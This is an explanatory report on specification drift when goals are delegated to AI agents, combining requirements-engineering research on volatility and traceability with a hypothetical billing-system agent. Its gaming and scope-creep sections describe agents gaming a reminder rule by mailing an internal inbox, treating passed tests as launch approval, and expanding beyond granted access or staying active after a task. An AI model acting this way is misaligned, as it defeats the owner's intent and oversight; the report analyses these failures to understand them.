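# Specification drift when goals are delegated to AI agents over long horizons

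## What a person asks for, what is written down and what the agent pursues

Specification drift is the growing divergence, over the course of delegated work, between what a person wants, the goals and constraints recorded for an AI agent, and the instructions the agent is acting on. It is largely a problem of elapsed time. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can correct a misunderstanding within seconds, but over two weeks of delegated work the person may change their mind and the agent may stray from its instructions, possibly with nobody checking. Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before agents existed, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from requirements engineering, the branch of their field concerned with finding out what people need from a system and writing it down.

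### How an agent carries a task

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by opening files, running code, querying databases or sending messages until it judges the task finished. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking the summaries that agents work from, describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model reasons over the conversation so far, calls a tool, observes the result and appends all of this to the conversation. The accumulated text is called the context, and the context window is the maximum length of text the model can take in. The context serves as the agent's working memory and holds the original instructions, observations, partial results and unfinished subgoals. A file that has dropped out of the context does not directly affect the next step unless the agent opens it again.

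A month of work will overflow the agent's context window many times. The usual solution is compaction, which replaces the long working history with a shorter summary. In the procedure that *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes, the surrounding software pauses the agent near the limit, has a language model summarize the transcript, and replaces the transcript with the summary. Developers often trigger compaction well before the window is full, because models become less accurate as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still in it. *Slipstream* cites reported losses of 13.9 to 85 percent.

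The model that writes the summary has to guess what later steps will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the process, points out that the summary is written before the agent finds out what it will have to look up in it. Each compaction also starts from the output of the previous one, so it can only discard more. Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all carry their summaries forward in this way. An agent that can reopen the original instructions can get around this loss if something prompts it to reread them.

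When a person delegates a goal over a long horizon, the agent takes hundreds or thousands of steps before anyone looks closely at the result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, stresses that small error rates per step compound. If an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently losing an instruction at each step, and the steps were independent, the instruction would survive 1,000 steps with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Real steps are not independent, and compaction probably concentrates the risk in a few moments, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale.

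Where the person records the goal also matters. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, note that intent stated only in a chat disappears with the session, so coworkers cannot review it and later agents cannot read it. Many programmers now write a specification file first and have the agent work from that. Agarwal and colleagues found such files in more than 73,000 public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, almost all of them begun in 2025 or later. Because a specification file outlasts the session, it can also go out of date.

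### A billing system in thirty days

Suppose that a magazine publisher has an agent rebuild its subscription billing over 30 days. On day 1 the owner writes four lines in a file, and the agent reads them:

- R1: charge subscribers monthly.
- R2: send a reminder 7 days before renewal.
- R3: keep customer records in the EU.
- R4: email no customer before the owner approves the launch.

R3 exists because one large client, a company that buys subscriptions for its staff, required it in its contract. The file does not mention the client.

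### How a specification can fail when nobody has touched it

Requirements engineers distinguish a requirement from a specification, though the two mean much the same in ordinary speech. The distinction follows Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", whose definitions are given in *Terminology*, a page of University of Waterloo course notes. A requirement expresses how the customer would like the world to be because of the machine. A statement of domain knowledge describes how the world is without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification also expresses a wish, but one that engineers can implement directly. Zave has summed up the paper's message by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

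In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde uses an automatic handbrake to illustrate the difference between a requirement and a specification. The requirement is that the brake releases when the motor physically speeds up. The software can only read a variable set by a sensor and write another that controls the brake, so the specification is that the brake variable is "off" whenever the motor variable is "up". To conclude that meeting the specification satisfies the requirement, an engineer must assume that the sensor tracks the motor and that the brake responds to its variable.

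Zave and Jackson write the general relation as

K, S ⊢ R

where K is the domain knowledge, S the specification, R the requirements, and the sign ⊢ means that what stands on the left proves what stands on the right. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the full list of five conditions under which they consider the work complete:

1. The customer has accepted R, and R as a whole expresses all the customer's desires for the project.
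2. Someone has checked that the statements in K are true of the environment.
3. S places no constraint on the environment, mentions only actions and states that the machine shares with it, and does not refer to the future.
4. A proof shows that K and S together yield R.
5. A proof shows that K and S are consistent with each other. Without this condition the fourth would be worthless, since in classical logic a contradiction proves anything at all.

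When instructions are in plain English, the argument that they meet the requirement is looser than a proof. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) give the example of a traffic light in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of teaching slides. If the light never shows green in both directions (S), and drivers obey the law and their cars work (K), then crossing traffic does not collide (R). They concede that this holds only "in a hand-wavy way". The relation is still useful as a checklist because people have to state K, which they otherwise leave out.

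R2 shows what they leave out. (The labels R1 to R4 are only line numbers. In Zave and Jackson's sense, R2 is closer to S than to R.) The owner presumably cares that subscribers learn of a charge in time to cancel it, and that is the requirement. R2 as written also breaks the rule about the future, since the renewal has not happened yet and a program can only compare today's date with a stored one. A strict version would be "When the stored renewal date is seven days away, send a reminder to the address on file." This gives the owner what they want only if the charge falls on the stored date, the address still works, the message gets past the spam filter, and people open their mail within a week.

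If a large mail provider starts treating the publisher's messages as spam, every reminder still goes out on time, but subscribers complain about charges they did not expect. The system still meets the specification but no longer satisfies the requirement, even though nobody has changed the text of either. New knowledge alone cannot cause this failure, because in classical logic a proof remains valid when premises are added. The proof breaks when a premise it relied on stops being true and has to be removed from K.

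Van Lamsweerde's handbrake has the same weakness. The car's owner wants the brake to release when the driver wants to start, and the designers treat a rise in motor speed as the sign of that wish. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so the brake releases even though the driver wants to stay put. He suggests that a false assumption may also explain a serious incident in Warsaw involving an Airbus A320 landing in the rain. The braking logic seems to have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane aquaplanes. In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) describes how a password system that works in an office can fail, unchanged, in a care home, where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them.

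*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), which applies the relation to systems that learn from data, lists three ways to repair it when it breaks. Engineers can change the specification so that it meets the old requirement in the new conditions, revise the requirement, or narrow the stated conditions under which the system is supposed to work. For the publisher, these would mean sending a text message as well, settling for a refund after the charge, or promising reminders only to readers whose mail provider lets them through. An agent could carry out any of these, but the choice belongs to the owner, who first has to find out that a premise has failed.

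### Where the gaps open

In Zave and Jackson's relation, R completely expresses the customer's desires and a machine implements S. Neither can be assumed over a month of delegated work, so this section distinguishes three terms. Intent is what the person wants now, whether or not they have written it down or fully decided it. The specification, from here on, is the recorded statement of what the agent is to achieve and respect. This is looser than Zave and Jackson's usage, since files like the publisher's mix wishes about the world with instructions to software. The working goal is the set of instructions the agent is acting on at a given moment. It is harder to determine than the specification, which can be read in the file, because it depends on what is in the context and how the model interprets it.

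On day 1, the owner's request, the written specification and the agent's goal roughly match. On day 10, the owner decides to sell annual plans and tells the sales staff, but does not think to update the file, so R1 still reads "monthly". This is a stale specification, one that no longer matches intent because the intent changed and nobody updated the record. The agent is not at fault, but the more faithfully it follows the file, the more monthly billing it builds.

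Suppose the owner remembers that evening and corrects R1. The specification is current again, but ten days of work rest on the old line. The agent has designed tables around twelve charges a year and a rule that retries a failed card before the next month's charge. It may also have noted that refunds need no special handling because a single month costs so little. All of this is leftover work, meaning plans, conclusions or products that rest on an instruction since withdrawn or replaced. The note about refunds is harder to spot than the tables because it may not contain the word "monthly". Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, observe that a summary may carry such conclusions forward because they look internally consistent.

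The switch to annual billing also affects R2, even though the owner did not change it. Under monthly billing, mail sent a few weeks before each renewal had shown whether a subscriber's address still worked. Now an address may go unused for a year, during which more readers will change jobs or email accounts, so the same seven-day reminder reaches fewer of the people it is meant for.

On day 15 the client behind R3 leaves. Keeping records in the EU still honours every contract the publisher has, so nothing fails. But if the owner wanted EU storage only for that client, R3 is now a needless restriction. It too is stale, because the owner's wish for EU storage ended with the contract, even if the owner has not thought about it. The agent cannot work this out from the file. Even if it learned that the client had left, dropping R3 would not be safe, because another contract or a law might require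 EU storage.

On day 20 the agent's context fills up and a compaction drops R4. The line is still in the file and the owner still means it, but the agent does not reopen the file, and nothing left in its context rules out emailing 40,000 subscribers to announce the new system. R4 is now a lost instruction, one that is still valid and recorded but that the agent no longer follows. Compaction is likely to drop instructions like R4. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. One reason, according to *The Horizon Gap*, is that a summarizer that selects for relevance to the task has no basis for keeping a prohibition that doesn't come up until the agent violates it, and R4 had not come up because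 the agent had no reason to email anyone during those 20 days.

Compaction is only one way an agent can lose an instruction. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", in which the goal is missing from later contexts, from "binding drift", in which the goal and the thing it concerns are both present but the model fails to connect them. In binding drift, an agent could have R4 in its context and still not treat a "welcome to your new account page" notice as an email to a customer. Restoring the instruction to the context fixes commitment drift but does little for binding drift.

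On day 25 the agent produces a sample invoice for a gift subscription, made out to the person who receives the magazine. The owner sees it and decides that the giver should pay. R1 to R4 don't cover gifts, and the owner had no view on the matter until then. This is undecided intent, where a person has no settled wish on a question until they see a case or a result. Zave and Jackson's opening condition fails here because no document can express all the customer's desires while some of them do not yet exist. Easterbrook treats this as normal, noting that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things she would like it to do. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) simulates users who may likewise revise their request when the agent first brings back something that meets it, mostly by keeping the core and adding conditions.

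It can be hard to tell whether an owner left a wish unspoken or had not yet decided. The owner may insist afterwards that of course the giver pays and that any sensible person would have known, and may be right. The difference matters in practice because a good question on day 1 would bring out an unspoken wish. If the owner had not decided, the same question might have got no real answer or, worse, a hasty one that the agent then built on.

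### Other meanings of drift

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. In *Wink*, a study of coding agents at Meta, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) count any deviation from the user's original requirements as specification drift. Zhang and colleagues use a much narrower term, "intent drift", which applies only when superseded parts of the user's intent still influence the agent's answer or action. The loss of R4 on day 20 is drift under the first definition but not the second, because nobody had superseded R4. Neither definition seems to cover an owner who changes their mind and tells no one, because the agent is still following the original request and Zhang and colleagues study changes that the user has voiced.

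Other papers use "drift" for gaps between other pairs of things. In *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), "silent drift" is the divergence between a specification and the code that arises because developers update the code and put off updating the document. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" only for an agent that acts on a stale or incomplete version of the facts although the current version is in its context. Comparing drift rates across these papers would therefore mean comparing different quantities. This report uses "specification drift" to mean a growing divergence among intent, specification and working goal, which covers most of these uses. Because that definition is so broad, a single figure for it would mean little, so it is better to examine one gap at a time.

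### Gaming, misgeneralization and scope creep

Three better-known failures look similar from outside, since in each of them a person ends up with something they did not want.

Specification gaming is satisfying the letter of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose. R2, for example, does not name a recipient for the reminder. An agent could comply with the wording by sending every reminder to an internal mailbox exactly seven days before renewal, and a log that counted reminders would show no fault. It could do this on day 1, with the file up to date and R2 in its context. In gaming, the agent exploits a gap between wording and intent that was there from the start, whereas in drift the gap opens as the work goes on. *Agent Drift* (2026) draws a parallel between the two because both kinds of system meet some nearby objective, such as finishing the task, while departing from what the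 person meant. The parallel seems right about the outcome, but it says little about the cause or the remedy. Tighter wording would help with the mailbox problem but would not have told the agent about the annual plans.

In goal misgeneralization, the fault arises during training. A model learns a goal that matched the intended one in every training case but differs from it in new conditions. For example, a model trained on software projects in which passing the final tests always meant permission to launch might learn to treat passed tests as approval. Even with R4 in its context, it would competently email the subscribers as soon as the tests passed. Putting R4 back in the context fixes the day 20 failure but would probably do nothing here, because the model already has the line and misreads what counts as approval. *Agent Drift* makes the related point that drift can occur without retraining,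 because the model's context changes while its parameters stay fixed.

Scope creep is project managers' term for growth in the amount of work as a customer keeps asking for more. If the publisher's owner adds a loyalty scheme on day 12 and a student discount on day 18, writes both into the file, and the agent builds both, the project has grown and will probably run late. There has been no drift, though, because intent, specification and working goal still agree.

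The growth can also come from the agent. It might notice that the login page is clumsy and rewrite it, or pull in the newsletter database to find lapsed readers, while still following R1 through R4. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a capable agent that goes beyond what it was allowed to do while trying to do a good job, each step reasonable on its own. It sorts the cases by what expands: the data the agent reads, how it uses its tools, the people or systems it affects, or how long it stays active after a one-off task. Whether these cases count as specification drift is partly a matter of convention, and Nanda and colleagues include unrequested changes in that category. But the rewritten login page would have been just as unrequested on day 1. The owner's wishes have not changed and the agent still has every instruction it was given, but the file contains no instruction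 about where to stop.

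## How often requirements change, and why

In the billing example, three events affected a four-line specification within 30 days: the owner switched to annual plans, the client behind the rule on EU storage left, and a sample invoice raised a question about gifts that the specification didn't answer. Requirements engineers have counted such changes in real projects, nearly all of which had teams of people building software to a plan for a year or more. Their counts give some idea of how quickly a specification goes out of date. Their records of what caused the changes are probably more useful here, because an agent that works fast avoids some of those causes but not others.

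### Measuring volatility

The usual measure is requirements volatility, the number of requirements that people add, delete or modify in a period, divided by the total number of requirements:

V = (A + D + M) / N

Suppose the publisher's owner edits R1, deletes R3 and adds a rule for gifts. Volatility for the month is 3/4, or 75 percent. If the owner instead tells the sales staff about annual plans but doesn't update the specification, volatility is zero, although the owner's wishes have changed just as much. The formula counts only changes to the specification, so low volatility doesn't show that the specification is up to date.

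*Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes between a requirement, which is what a document states, and a need, which is what users and customers actually need. It argues that a manager can always reduce the rate of requirements change to zero by refusing all changes. The project may then finish on time and within budget but deliver something that no longer meets the need. The argument seems sound, though the paper offers no data and its graphs have no scales.

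The formula also gives every change the same weight. Fixing a typing error in R2 and moving R1 from monthly to annual billing each count as one modification, though the typing error takes a minute to fix and the billing change undoes ten days of work. The result also depends on how finely the owner divides the requirements. If the owner had written R1 as 20 detailed rules about invoices and failed cards, the switch to annual plans might have counted as a dozen changes. Finally, a single percentage doesn't separate creep from churn. *COSYSMO Requirements Volatility Workshop* (Valerdi and Peña, 2010) defines creep as growth in the number or scope of requirements, and churn as frequent rework that doesn't necessarily add any.

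### One release of a large product

In *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004) applied the formula to one release of a business software product. The company, which they call Global Development Systems, had about 180 developers in Australia and New Zealand working on about 8 million lines of code. The project followed a waterfall plan, in which a team completes the requirements before designing the system and the design before writing the code. Anyone who wanted to change an approved document had to file a change request. The researchers collected 78 requests, of which 42 concerned requirements.

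Volatility in 2002 ran as follows:

| Month | Volatility |
|---|---|
| April | 6.90% |
| May | 16.85% |
| June | 4.44% |
| July | 6.45% |
| August | 4.83% |
| September | 1.02% |
| October | 0.68% |
| November | 0% |

Changes peaked in May, while reviewers were finishing their work on the requirements specification. A smaller rise came in July, at the end of design. Nurmuliani and colleagues give an overall rate of 6 percent, which they say is considered tolerable.

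That 6 percent seems to be a monthly figure, since it matches the average of the seven months in which anything changed. *Investigating Requirements Volatility during Software Development Projects* (Nurmuliani, 2007), a doctoral thesis on the same company, reports 58 additions, 24 deletions and 30 modifications among this release's detailed requirements, and six changes to high-level ones. The monthly percentages fit those counts if the release began with about 260 detailed requirements and ended with 294. In that case, the 112 detailed changes come to 43 percent of the starting number. Someone still working in November from the March version would have lacked up to 58 requirements and might have been building up to 24 that the company had dropped.

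The researchers identified three causes by comparing the request forms with other project documents and interviewing managers. Customers' needs and the market had changed, developers had come to understand the product better, and the company had adjusted its own goals, for example by cutting scope when it was short of resources. The developers' better understanding showed up in design reviews, technical discussions and detailed analysis. The forms often contained little information about why anyone wanted the change, so the classification of causes depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

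The thesis also shows that the number of changes can be a poor guide to the effort they require. Volatility was by far the highest in May, but the changes in July and August took more effort, mainly because they included new requirements that arrived late. By contrast, most modifications only reworded a requirement to make it clearer.

Nurmuliani also followed the company's next release and found 147 changes. The team built this release in iterations, on a technical platform it had not used before. Volatility peaked at the end of design, in October 2003, when the team deleted 24 detailed requirements, modified 20 and added 2. Many of the requirements added over the whole project were ones the team had missed, and reviewers noticed the gaps when they read the design documents. The project manager explained that "no one knew in the beginning that we would need these requirements". Working in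 iterations evidently did not prevent these omissions, although the new platform makes it hard to compare the two releases.

### Two percent a month

In *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (2011), the software consultant Capers Jones reports that requirements change at more than 2 percent per calendar month, a much-quoted figure. Measured rates range from under 1 percent to over 4 percent. In his examples, he measures size in function points, a unit based on what a program does for its users, such as the inputs it takes and the outputs it produces. A system that starts at 10,000 function points and takes 36 months to build can easily gain another 3,000.

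In those examples the figure measures growth, so it should be lower than a count of all changes. The Australian release can be roughly compared with Jones's figures. It grew from 260 to 294 requirements over seven months, a little under 2 percent a month, which is close to his average. Averaged over the project's full 16 months, growth was less than 1 percent a month, at the bottom of his range.

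Jones's 2 percent figure seems to rest mainly on his firm's consulting work. The magazine Baseline attributes a rate of about 2 percent of the original requirements list per month to that firm, Software Productivity Research. As an example of its data, Jones (2004) describes about 250 large projects, all of 10,000 function points or more, that the firm examined between 1995 and 2004. Organizations that hire consultants are not a random sample, and some of his most striking cases come from legal disputes. In *Preventing Software Failure*, Jones mentions an arbitration over a project that grew from 15,000 to more than 20,000 function points, at nearly 5 percent a month. The detailed tables in the 2011 paper are predictions from his own estimating tool. The 2 percent figure is therefore best treated as an experienced consultant's rule of thumb.

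### What changes cost on a government project

The most detailed record here of the effort that changes require comes from a software company with 300 staff and offices in England and Ireland. Between April 2009 and August 2010, it built a system for a government customer, with about 15 developers and analysts and a waterfall plan. Researchers helped the company design a new change log before the work began. For each change, the log recorded the effort in days, the value to the customer, the source, the number of groups that had to agree, and the activity that revealed the change.

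The company delivered 240 requirements with 4,222 days of effort. It recorded 282 changes during this work, which took 2,405.5 of those days, or 57 percent. Only 40 requirements did not change, and the average requirement changed 3.5 times.

The researchers also measured volatility by cost, dividing the cost of changes to each requirement by the original estimate for that requirement. Thirty requirements exceeded 500 percent, and the highest reached 1,831 percent. Changes to 31 percent of the requirements accounted for 80 percent of the total cost of changes.

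The researchers sorted the changes by source. Organisation changes came from the customer's structure or ways of working. Vision changes altered what the product was supposed to be, and specification changes came from flaws in the written requirements or a better understanding of them. Solution changes concerned the technical design. Only one change came from the market, and the researchers set it aside.

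| Source of change | Opportunities to improve the product | Needed three or more groups to agree | Main way it came to light | Manager had very little control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 89% | 22% | Events outside the project (59%) | 26% |
| Vision | 75% | 33% | Demonstrations (50%) | 4% |
| Specification | 57% | 8% | Testing (63%) | 2% |
| Solution | under half | 0% | Turning one work product into the next (100%) | 3% |

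Specification changes accounted for the largest share of the total cost, 46 percent, because there were so many of them. Organisation changes had the highest median cost, followed by vision, specification and solution changes, though the difference between organisation and vision could be due to chance. The types of change that cost more also tended to have higher value. The customer rated about half of all changes, and 91 percent of solution changes, as having very low value. Only organisation and vision changes received the highest rating.

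So the changes that took the most work tended to be the ones worth making. About 70 percent of the effort spent on changes, 1,677 days, went into changes that the customer and the company agreed to call opportunities, compared with 559 days for defects. Invoices were based partly on these labels, so both sides had a financial interest in how changes were classified.

Changes that needed agreement from more stakeholder groups also took more work. The median implementation effort was 2 days when one group had to agree, 4 days for two groups and 10 days for three or more. Large changes probably affect more departments to begin with.

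The most worrying finding is that about 55 percent of specification changes came to light only in user acceptance testing, when the customer tries out the nearly finished system before accepting it. That phase accounted for 38 percent of the cost of all changes. The project manager thought that better techniques or more time would have exposed many specification changes sooner, such as changes to screen layout. No technique would have helped with a new list of web browsers to support, which followed from a study the customer's organization made of browser use.

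A project manager and a senior analyst also predicted which qualities would make a requirement volatile. They were right that requirements with more links to others would change more, and the rank correlation was 0.59. But the complexity of the business problem showed no relation to volatility, and technically complex requirements changed slightly less than simple ones. This may be because teams take more care over requirements that look difficult.

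### Impressions of volatility

Experienced people can misjudge which requirements have changed, as well as which will change. Loconsole and Börstler looked back over an industrial project with 14 use case models, which are structured descriptions of how people use a system. They found no correlation between the recorded changes and the volatility that people on the project perceived. The length of a model was a better guide, since longer models changed more. With only 14 models, the study could have missed a modest correlation, but the result is a reason for caution about research that asks people how volatile their projects were.

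For *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance*, Zowghi and Nurmuliani (2002) wrote to 430 Australian companies and received 52 usable replies about recent projects. Projects with more volatile requirements were more likely to run late and overspend. Volatility had a correlation of −0.41 with finishing on time and −0.31 with finishing on budget. However, respondents gave their impressions from memory, and someone who remembers a project as late may well remember its requirements as chaotic.

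Valerdi and Peña report two small surveys of experienced engineers, mostly from defence and space projects. Every respondent agreed that a poor initial understanding of the system or the customer's needs causes requirements volatility. Changes in an organisation's structure and policies received the least agreement of any cause. This does not necessarily contradict the findings from the government project, where organisation changes were individually costly but specification changes added more to the total cost.

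More recent evidence is scarce. *Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design* (Aaramaa, Dasanayake and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews held in November and December 2014 with 15 people who designed software at a European company. *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (Dasanayake, Aaramaa and colleagues, 2019) appears to use the same interviews.

The two papers cover teams that had given up waterfall plans and worked in short cycles with frequently updated task lists. Requirements still changed, which the papers attribute to uncertain requirements, a shifting business environment, poor communication and dependence on outside parties. Neither paper counts the changes. There seem to be no comparable monthly counts yet for projects delegated to AI agents.

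### Stable and volatile requirements

Not every requirement is equally exposed. Harker, Eason and Dobson (1993), in *The change and evolution of requirements as a challenge to the practice*, separated stable requirements, which come from the technical core of a business, from five changing classes:

- Mutable requirements change because the organization's surroundings change.
- Emergent requirements appear as stakeholders take part in working out what they need.
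- Consequential requirements follow from people using the system.
- Adaptive requirements reflect the different ways in which people carry out a task in particular situations.
- Migration requirements come from the constraints of a planned change in the organization.

*Enduring and volatile requirements* (Sommerville, 2008) adapts the scheme and illustrates it with a hospital. A hospital will always have requirements about patients, doctors, nurses and treatments, but if the funding of care changes, it may have to collect different information about the same treatments.

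The publisher, likewise, will presumably always have subscribers who pay for magazines. How often they pay is a mutable requirement, and the rule on gifts is an emergent one, but R1 to R4 all look equally permanent in the file. An agent guessing which line will change next might do better to consider what each one depends on than how firmly the owner phrased it.

### The calendar and the demonstration

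For delegated work, a cruder division into two classes may be more useful than five. Some changes come from outside events, such as a client leaving, a legislature passing a law or a competitor cutting its prices. These happen at some rate per month, regardless of how much the team has built. Other changes happen when someone sees a result or works through a detail and realizes that they want something else, so their frequency depends on how much people have looked at.

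Davis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. Nobody on the project can alter the rate at which actual needs change. People's perception of their needs changes when they answer an analyst's questions, try a prototype or see an early version. A team could reduce these changes in perception by avoiding such occasions, but Davis and colleagues call doing so "mere folly".

The government project fits this division fairly well. Outside events revealed most of the organisation changes, while demonstrations and testing revealed most of the specification changes and at least half of the vision changes. Respondents to the Australian survey also reported that requirements fluctuated after users had seen early prototypes. Jones (1996), in *Strategies for managing requirements creep*, traces volatility mainly to attempts to automate activities that people only partly understand. Seeing a result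 may reveal what users already wanted or help create a new want, and the specification has to change in either case.

The distinction matters because agents may take far less time than human teams to build the same thing. Suppose that outside events cause 10 changes a year, and that people discover one change for every 20 features they see. The expected number of changes is then

E = 10T + F/20

where T is the length of the project in years and F is the number of features shown. A team that takes 12 months over 200 features can expect 10 changes from outside and 10 from discovery. An agent that builds the same 200 features in two weeks can expect about 0.4 from outside and, if someone looks at everything, still 10 from discovery. The work goes 26 times faster, but the number of changes only falls by about half.

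This is an inference from the older studies, and nobody has measured it with agents. The two rates are invented, and the evidence for the division comes largely from single projects run by people on waterfall plans. Such plans delay hands-on use until the end, so they probably make discovery look later than it has to be. Human developers who find a gap tend to file a change request, whereas an agent might fill it with a guess that no change log would show.

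The equal split may overstate how much speed helps. On the government project, the average requirement changed 2.5 times because of specification changes and less than once because of each other source. If discovery accounted for 15 of the 20 changes in the illustration, the two-week project would still face about 15 changes, and speed would have removed only a quarter of the original 20. Easier building could also lead people to ask for more. An owner who orders 600 features because the agent can manage them should expect 30 discoveries.

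Even short runs are at risk. With an average of 0.4 outside changes per two-week run, about one run in three will have at least one, assuming the changes arrive independently. The agent will then keep following a stale specification unless somebody updates the file or tells it about the change.

The 12-month team deals with a change about every two and a half weeks, while the owner of the two-week project has to settle about one every working day. If each feature counts as one requirement, monthly volatility rises from 0.8 percent to about 11 percent, even though there are fewer changes in total. Monthly volatility would therefore be a misleading way to compare agents with human teams, and changes per feature would be fairer.

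If the owner doesn't look at anything for two weeks, the ten discoveries all come at the end, after the agent has built other features on top of the ones the owner wants to change. With 200 features built one after another, an average of about 100 come after any given one. If the owner looked after every 20, an average of about 10 would follow a given feature before the next look. Not all of those later features would depend on the mistaken one, so these numbers are upper limits on how many would need changing, but the tenfold difference gives an idea of how much rework waiting can add.

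Outside changes also continue after delivery. In the illustration, the other 9.6 changes arrive during the remaining 50 weeks of the year, when the system is already finished. Jones estimates that applications in use keep growing by 4 to 15 percent a year. Finishing early still helps, because the agent has no half-built work to untangle, but someone has to keep the specification current after the agent stops.

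The formula also leaves out that some discoveries take time, however quickly the agent builds the system. Harker and colleagues' consequential requirements, for example, come from using the system. The publisher's owner can look at a sample gift invoice on day 25, but will not see how subscribers react to their first annual renewal until a year after they sign up.

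## What is lost when the reason for a requirement is not recorded

Nurmuliani and colleagues studied an Australian company where change request forms often contained little information about why the changes were wanted. The publisher's file has a similar gap. R3, the rule on EU storage, does not mention the client whose departure on day 15 may have left the rule without a purpose.

Requirements engineers treat this as a failure of traceability, the ability to follow a requirement back to its origin and forward to everything built from it. Tracing R3 backward would lead to the client's contract and the salesperson who negotiated it, which would help someone decide whether R3 should change. Tracing it forward would show what they would have to redo if it did: the agent's choice of data centre, the backup settings there and perhaps a test that checks where the records are.

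### Before and after the specification

*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of traceability. Pre-specification traceability covers what happened before a requirement entered the specification, such as the conversations and compromises that produced it. Post-specification traceability covers what follows from the requirement, including designs, code and tests. This differs from the distinction between backward and forward tracing, because people can trace in either direction on either side of the specification. A programmer who starts from a database setting and works back to R3 is tracing backward, but will get only as far as the file that contains R3.

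Their research took a year and involved more than 100 practitioners with nine months to 30 years of experience. They held five one-hour focus groups with 37 people at five sites of one British company. They also sent a short questionnaire to 80 people, of whom 69 percent replied, and a more detailed one to 39, of whom 85 percent replied. They discussed the answers in follow-up interviews, sat in on requirements workshops, sometimes taking part, and reviewed over 100 commercial tools and research products.

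Gotel and Finkelstein concluded that most of the problems blamed on poor traceability came from the period before the specification was written, while the tools mainly covered the period after it. They don't publish a count of problems for each period, so "most" reflects their interpretation of what practitioners told them.

The practitioners agreed that the most useful things to know about a requirement's early history were its ultimate source and who had helped bring it into the specification. When documents didn't answer their questions, they looked for those people, and their most common complaint was that they couldn't find or reach them, sometimes because of office politics and sometimes because nobody had kept track. Specifications then went out of date, partly because the people who understood them were not involved in updating them. Small projects had less trouble with this because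 everyone knew who was responsible for what.

### Who has to write the reason down

Gotel and Finkelstein traced the neglect of reasons to a conflict between the people who could record them and the people who later need them. Recording a reason is extra, low-priority work that usually benefits someone else. Those who need the record can't say in advance what it should include, because that depends on a task that hasn't come up yet. On day 1, the publisher's owner knows about the client and has no use for a note. On day 15, someone might have questions that nobody would have thought to list on day 1, such as which clause of the contract mattered, whether it covered backups and who had agreed to it.

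Gotel and Finkelstein report that the problems get worse when the same person records the reason and later needs it. They don't explain why, but presumably people who know a reason well don't expect to forget it.

Ramesh (1998), in *Factors Influencing Requirements Traceability Practice*, found a similar imbalance in 28 focus groups at 26 organizations. Nine of the organizations kept trace links mainly because a sponsor or a standard demanded it, and did not record the reasons behind their work. "If nobody pays you to document and trace, then you don't do it," one participant said. Some people also feared that writing down their expertise would put their jobs at risk. The other 17 organizations took traceability more seriously, but many kept detailed records only for their most critical requirements. One organization gave every requirement an owner who had to be able to justify it.

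Regulation doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes an analysis of documents that manufacturers submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration for medical device approval. In every submission, the manufacturer had tried to follow the agency's guidance on traceability. Almost all the submissions still had serious deficiencies, such as missing or redundant links, and it was very difficult to understand why individual links were there.

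In *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 67 articles and interviewed ten practitioners. They identified 13 uses for links between a requirement and its origin, including clearing up ambiguous wording, finding someone who can answer a question and deciding which requirements matter most. The consultants they interviewed were more aware of these uses than people who worked on particular projects. That fits the older findings, since companies often call in consultants after something has gone wrong, and the consultants then have to reconstruct reasons that others failed to record. These are benefits people expect or remember, though, and researchers have tested few of the many proposed recording techniques on more than one project.

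### What trace links are worth

The best measurements concern links from requirements to code, rather than to the reasons behind them. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) had 71 people repeat real maintenance tasks from two software projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so the results would depend less on programming skill. With links, they worked 24 percent faster on average and produced 50 percent more correct solutions.

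In *benefits from requirements traceability when maintaining software systems*, the software vendor itemis reports that participants solved 461 tasks on a project scheduler and a medical records system, both written in Java. Traceability links cut the average time from 889 seconds to 678 and raised the share of correct solutions from 50 to 74 percent, which is the relative increase described as "50 percent more".

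Because the experimenters decided which tasks came with links, this is good evidence that the links caused the improvement. But the participants received the links ready-made, and the experiment did not measure how much work it takes to create them and keep them current over years. The links led from requirements to code and contained no reasons. Several participants asked for comments explaining the links, and one of them had sometimes found the links confusing.

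A follow-up study by Rempel and Mäder looked at defects in medium to large open-source projects. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) reports that they rated how well each component's existing traceability links supported a given development activity, then compared the ratings with the number of defects. Mäder concludes that traceability significantly affects the defect rate, but the correlation could have other explanations. Developers who record links may also test more carefully, and constant time pressure could leave a component with both poor links and many defects.

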